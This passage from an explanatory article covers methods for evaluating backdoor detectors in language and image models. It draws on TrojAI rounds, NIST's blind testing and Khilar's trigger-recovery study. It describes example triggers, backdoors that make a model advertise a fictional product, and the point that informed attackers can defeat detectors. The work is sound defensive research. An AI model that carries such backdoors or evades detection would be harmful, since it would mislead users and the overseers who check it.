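The laboratory then checks that each backdoor works. If it discards the models that fail, its results will apply only to backdoors that pass. An attacker who can use a trigger many times may be satisfied with a backdoor that works only some of the time. TrojAI's organisers generally required strong backdoors, and later tested the competitors' detectors on some of the weaker ones they had left out. In a question-answering round, AUROC fell by less than 0.05 for the typical detector. In a language-model round, four teams had a perfect AUROC of 1.00 on the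 official test, but the worst of the four did little better than guessing on models with less reliable backdoors.

A poor recipe for planting backdoors can also make them too easy to find. In an early TrojAI language-model round, one trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". The phrase appeared so often in training that the model would supply the other two words when given only "mercury". The organisers responded by creating backdoors with subtler effects, including one that made the model answer a question correctly and then advertise a fictional product.

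### Splitting the models

The laboratory divides its models into three sets:

| Set | Clean models | Backdoored models | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 20 | 20 | Trying out ideas |
| Calibration | 99 | 0 | Setting the threshold |
| Test | 100 | 60 | Measuring the error rates |

All data from one model, including its prompts and repeated scans, stays in one set. The calibration and test sets have the same mix of recipes and harmless phrases.

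The threshold is the highest score among the 99 calibration models, so a new clean model has a 1% chance of exceeding it on average. In the test, one false alarm among the 100 clean models would give an upper limit of 4.7% on the false positive rate, and two would give 6.2%. The laboratory can therefore afford only one. It gets two or more if the two highest of all 199 clean scores both belong to test models, so its chance of meeting the target is

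1 − (100/199 × 99/198) ≈ 75%

With 200 clean test models, the scanner could raise up to four false alarms and still meet the false positive requirement, and its chance of doing so would rise to 87%. It must also catch at least 54 of the 60 backdoored models, which would put the lower limit on its true positive rate at 81%.

TrojAI's results show why a detector's scores on training models are a poor guide to its performance on unseen ones. In round 4, one team's early submissions did very well on the public training models but poorly on the hidden ones. Its next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, so choosing by training score would have meant choosing the wrong version.

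A claim about unfamiliar recipes needs another test set, made with recipes that the laboratory didn't use for development or calibration. Reese and colleagues checked how detectors from three image rounds performed on models from the other rounds. One team's detectors did well on round 3, which the team had built them for, but poorly on rounds 2 and 4.

### A trivial baseline

The laboratory should also run a very simple method on the same models. For a scanner that reads weights, the simple method could be measuring the total size of the weight changes. If this measure separates backdoored models from clean ones as well as the scanner does, the scanner may only be detecting a difference in training.

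Once a backdoor's trigger is known, a defender can edit the model's weights to weaken the trigger's effect, or simply delete the trigger word from every prompt. Khilar compared the two defenses across six triggers. Editing the weights reduced the average attack success rate from 1.00 to 0.10, while deleting the word reduced it to 0.05 and preserved slightly more of the model's ordinary accuracy. Khilar therefore did not present the edit as the paper's defensive contribution.

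In TrojAI's early rounds, the baseline was a detector that gave every model a 50% probability of having a backdoor. The organisers set the target at half that detector's cross-entropy, so a team couldn't succeed by doing only slightly better than guessing.

### How TrojAI kept its test models hidden

TrojAI's competitors never received the test models. They packaged their detectors as self-contained software and sent them to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran them on its own machines with no network connection and returned the scores. Reese and colleagues explain that giving out the models would have let people inspect them by hand, but the programme wanted to test automatic detection. NIST also provided a small set of public models so that teams could check that their software ran properly.

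A small laboratory can run a blind test without special equipment. One person renames the model files at random and keeps the list of which are backdoored. Another runs the scanner with its settings fixed and hands over all the verdicts before seeing the list.

Round 3 of TrojAI, in December 2020, had 1,008 training models, 288 test models and 288 holdout models, all image classifiers. If half were clean and half backdoored, in line with the programme as a whole, there were 504 of each for training, 144 of each for testing and 144 of each in the holdout set. If a detector with a fixed threshold raised no alarms on the 144 clean test models, its false positive rate would be below about 2%. If it also raised none on the clean holdout models, the limit would be about 1%.

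TrojAI's official measures, cross-entropy and AUROC, do not give an error rate at a fixed threshold. The round had enough clean models to support a claim about false alarms, but a team would have had to set a threshold on the training models and count the false alarms separately.

From round 3, the organisers also trained the models to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make an untampered model go wrong. This suppresses natural triggers, and Reese and colleagues say it makes planted backdoors easier to tell apart from ordinary weaknesses. But most downloaded models have probably not had this training, so a detector could raise more false alarms on them than on TrojAI's clean models.

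Competitors in later rounds had far fewer training models. A March 2021 round on judging the sentiment of text had 1,656, and the next round, a month later, had 48. Both rounds had about 500 test models. In some later rounds, competitors received only one clean and one backdoored model. Having fewer training models was more realistic, since few people checking a downloaded model will have hundreds of similar models with known histories.

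The test sets also shrank when the programme moved to large language models. The round in which four teams achieved a perfect AUROC used only 12 test models. If six of those were clean, a detector that raised no false alarms on them could still have a false positive rate of 39% on clean models in general.

Reese and colleagues checked whether repeated submissions had let teams tune their detectors to the hidden test set. They compared scores on the test and holdout models in round 4 and found no sign of such tuning. A laboratory that runs its test once doesn't need this check, but it needs new test models if it changes the scanner after seeing the results.

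### Khilar's frozen rule

One person can do much of this with small models and an ordinary graphics processor, as Khilar's study shows. Khilar developed the weight-reading method on 23 triggers and wrote down the final version before inventing four new triggers that shared no words with the earlier ones. The method's top-ranked candidate was part of the trigger in all 12 models.

Khilar later changed the rule for choosing which layers to read, partly because of experiments on those four triggers. The triggers were no longer a fair test of the whole method, so Khilar froze the new rule and invented four new ones.

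The main result is that the method recovered 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. Eight of the 14 models use the newest triggers, with two training runs for each trigger. The other six come from a different model family and use two of the earlier triggers, so they are a new test of the scoring method but not of the choice of layers. Khilar states this difference in the paper.

| What counts as one case | Successes | Lower limit on the recovery rate |
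|---|---|---|
| Every model | 14 of 14 | 81% |
| Every trigger | 6 of 6 | 61% |
| Only triggers new to the whole method | 4 of 4 | 47% |

Even the result in the bottom row is strong evidence that the weights contain a signal, because a random guess among tens of thousands of tokens would almost never be right. It is weaker evidence of how often the method would succeed on a new trigger.

The decoys make the task harder, but word frequency could still explain the result. Across "Quartz ledger:" and its five decoys, "Quartz" and "ledger" each occur in three phrases, while every other word occurs in one. All six triggers in the main result have decoys with this pattern. If the phrases are equally common in training, a method that found only the unusual word that appeared most often in training would also score 14 of 14.

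Frequency probably isn't the whole explanation. During development, Khilar compared backdoored models with honest twins, trained only on honest answers, and part of the trigger still ranked first. A new test could settle the question by using decoy words as often as trigger words, or by training an honest twin for every new trigger.

Khilar also publishes unfavorable results. One proposed improvement reduced recovery from 8 of 8 ordinary backdoors to 3 of 8, and Khilar withdraws two claims from earlier drafts. The paper reports that attackers who know how the method works can defeat it.

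These results are about naming the trigger in models that do have backdoors. Deciding whether a model has a backdoor needs a separate test, because clean models trained at a lower learning rate caused false alarms.

### What to report

Medicine has a standard for reporting this kind of study. STARD 2015, by Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, is a list of 30 items that researchers should report when they measure the accuracy of a diagnostic test. Most of the items carry over to backdoor detection with small changes:

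| In a medical study | In a study of a backdoor detector |
|---|---|
| The intended use of the test | Screening a repository, checking one suspect model or monitoring prompts |
| How the researchers selected patients | The base models, recipes and attacks, and how many models they discarded |
| How they established who had the disease | Training records, and a check that each backdoor works |
| Which cutoffs they chose in advance | The threshold rule and the models used to set it |
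| Whether the people running the test knew the diagnosis | Whether the people running the detector knew which models had backdoors |
| How severe the disease was, and what other conditions the healthy patients had | Attack success rates, and any harmless phrases the clean models had learned |
| Inconclusive and missing results | Crashes and scans that ran out of time |
| Results for patients with and without the disease, with intervals | The four outcome counts, with intervals, for each attack and recipe |

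The item on selection would greatly change how people read some backdoor studies. TrojAI's organisers published 19,264 models and had 28,235 left over, which were either extras or had failed the accuracy requirements. They report both totals, but many smaller studies don't report how many models they trained and discarded.

Missing results can also bias a test. In one analysis, Reese and colleagues included only detectors that could process more than half of the models. If a detector cannot process the hardest models and the researchers leave those models out of the count, its error rates will look too low.

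STARD also covers the planned sample size, access to the full protocol and sources of funding, all of which apply without change. A few items matter less here, such as the interval between a new test and the one that confirms the diagnosis, because a model file, unlike a patient, stays the same unless someone edits or converts it.

STARD has no item for an opponent who adapts, because a disease doesn't change in response to a published test. A paper on backdoor detection should report who tried to evade the detector, what they knew about it and how hard they tried. STARD also covers only reporting, so researchers can follow every item and still have poorly matched clean models.

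### Costs and objections

**Clean models are expensive to train.** Reese and colleagues say that TrojAI's simpler models took 5 to 10 hours each to train on an A100, a graphics processor used in data centres. At that rate, the 299 models in the invented plan would take about 1,500 to 3,000 processor-hours, or $3,000 to $6,000 at $2 an hour. The cost can be much lower for small fine-tunes and far higher for large language models.

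The objection about cost is reasonable for the largest models, and even TrojAI had few test models of that size. The sensible response is to publish a narrower claim with a wider interval. Using the same clean models as controls for every attack in a study also spreads their cost. Laboratories could share clean models for development too, but a shared set gradually becomes less useful for final tests as researchers learn what works on it.

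Early studies need freedom to explore, and requiring 300 models for every new idea would stop a lot of useful work. The protocol restricts only the final test. Khilar tried many versions of the method on the 23 development triggers, and the only loss was that those triggers could no longer count as independent evidence. A paper that stops after the exploratory stage is still worth publishing if it describes itself as exploratory.

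**Nobody can certify that public models are clean.** An upper limit on the false positive rate doesn't require certification. If b is the share of public models with backdoors, then

alarm rate = b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR

so the false positive rate can't exceed the alarm rate divided by (1 − b). If at most 1% of the models have backdoors, the false positive rate is at most 1.01 times the alarm rate. A laboratory can therefore count every alarm on a public model as false and get a slightly pessimistic answer.

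Setting the threshold on public models is risky because one of them could be backdoored and score high enough to push the threshold up. The detector would then miss similar backdoors. Models that the laboratory trained itself are safer, provided they resemble the public ones.

**No test covers unknown attacks.** The true positive rate applies only to the types of attack in the test, and a larger test won't change that. A laboratory can get some idea of how its detector handles unfamiliar attacks by leaving one type out of development and using it only in the final test. But the result covers only that type, and the next unfamiliar attack may be quite different.

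The false positive rate depends on clean models, which the attacker doesn't choose. A laboratory therefore doesn't need to know what attackers will try next to establish that its scanner rarely flags ordinary fine-tunes.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

A detector can be worth writing about long before it is ready for use, as long as the claim matches the evidence so far:

| Evidence | Claim it permits |
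|---|---|
| A score chosen in advance is higher for a few backdoored models than for matched clean ones | "A signal exists" |
| The difference remains when clean models have learned harmless phrases and come from several recipes | "The signal is related to the backdoor, and not just to fine-tuning or odd phrases" |
| A frozen detector with a calibrated threshold runs once on new models | "It has these error rates, within these limits, for these attacks and recipes" |
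| The error rates hold on models that other people made in other ways | "It works beyond our own laboratory" |
| Skilled people who know the method try to evade it and fail | "It withstood these attempts" |
| The false positive rate is low enough for the base rate, on thousands of models like those in use | "It is fit for screening at this error rate" |

The invented plan would support the third row's claim about error rates. Khilar's recovery results show that a signal exists and extends to new triggers, and the comparison with honest twins suggests that the signal is related to the backdoor. TrojAI's larger rounds were suitably designed and large enough to support a claim about error rates, though the official scores supported a claim about ranking.

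Screening requires much more evidence than the rest. In the earlier example with 1 backdoored model in 1,000, more than half of the alarms were false even at a false positive rate of 0.1%. To show a rate that low, a laboratory would need to scan 2,995 clean models without a single alarm. Training that many at TrojAI's pace would take 15,000 to 30,000 processor-hours, so the only practical option for most laboratories is probably to scan public models and count every alarm as false. They would still need their own backdoored models to show that the scanner detects backdoors.
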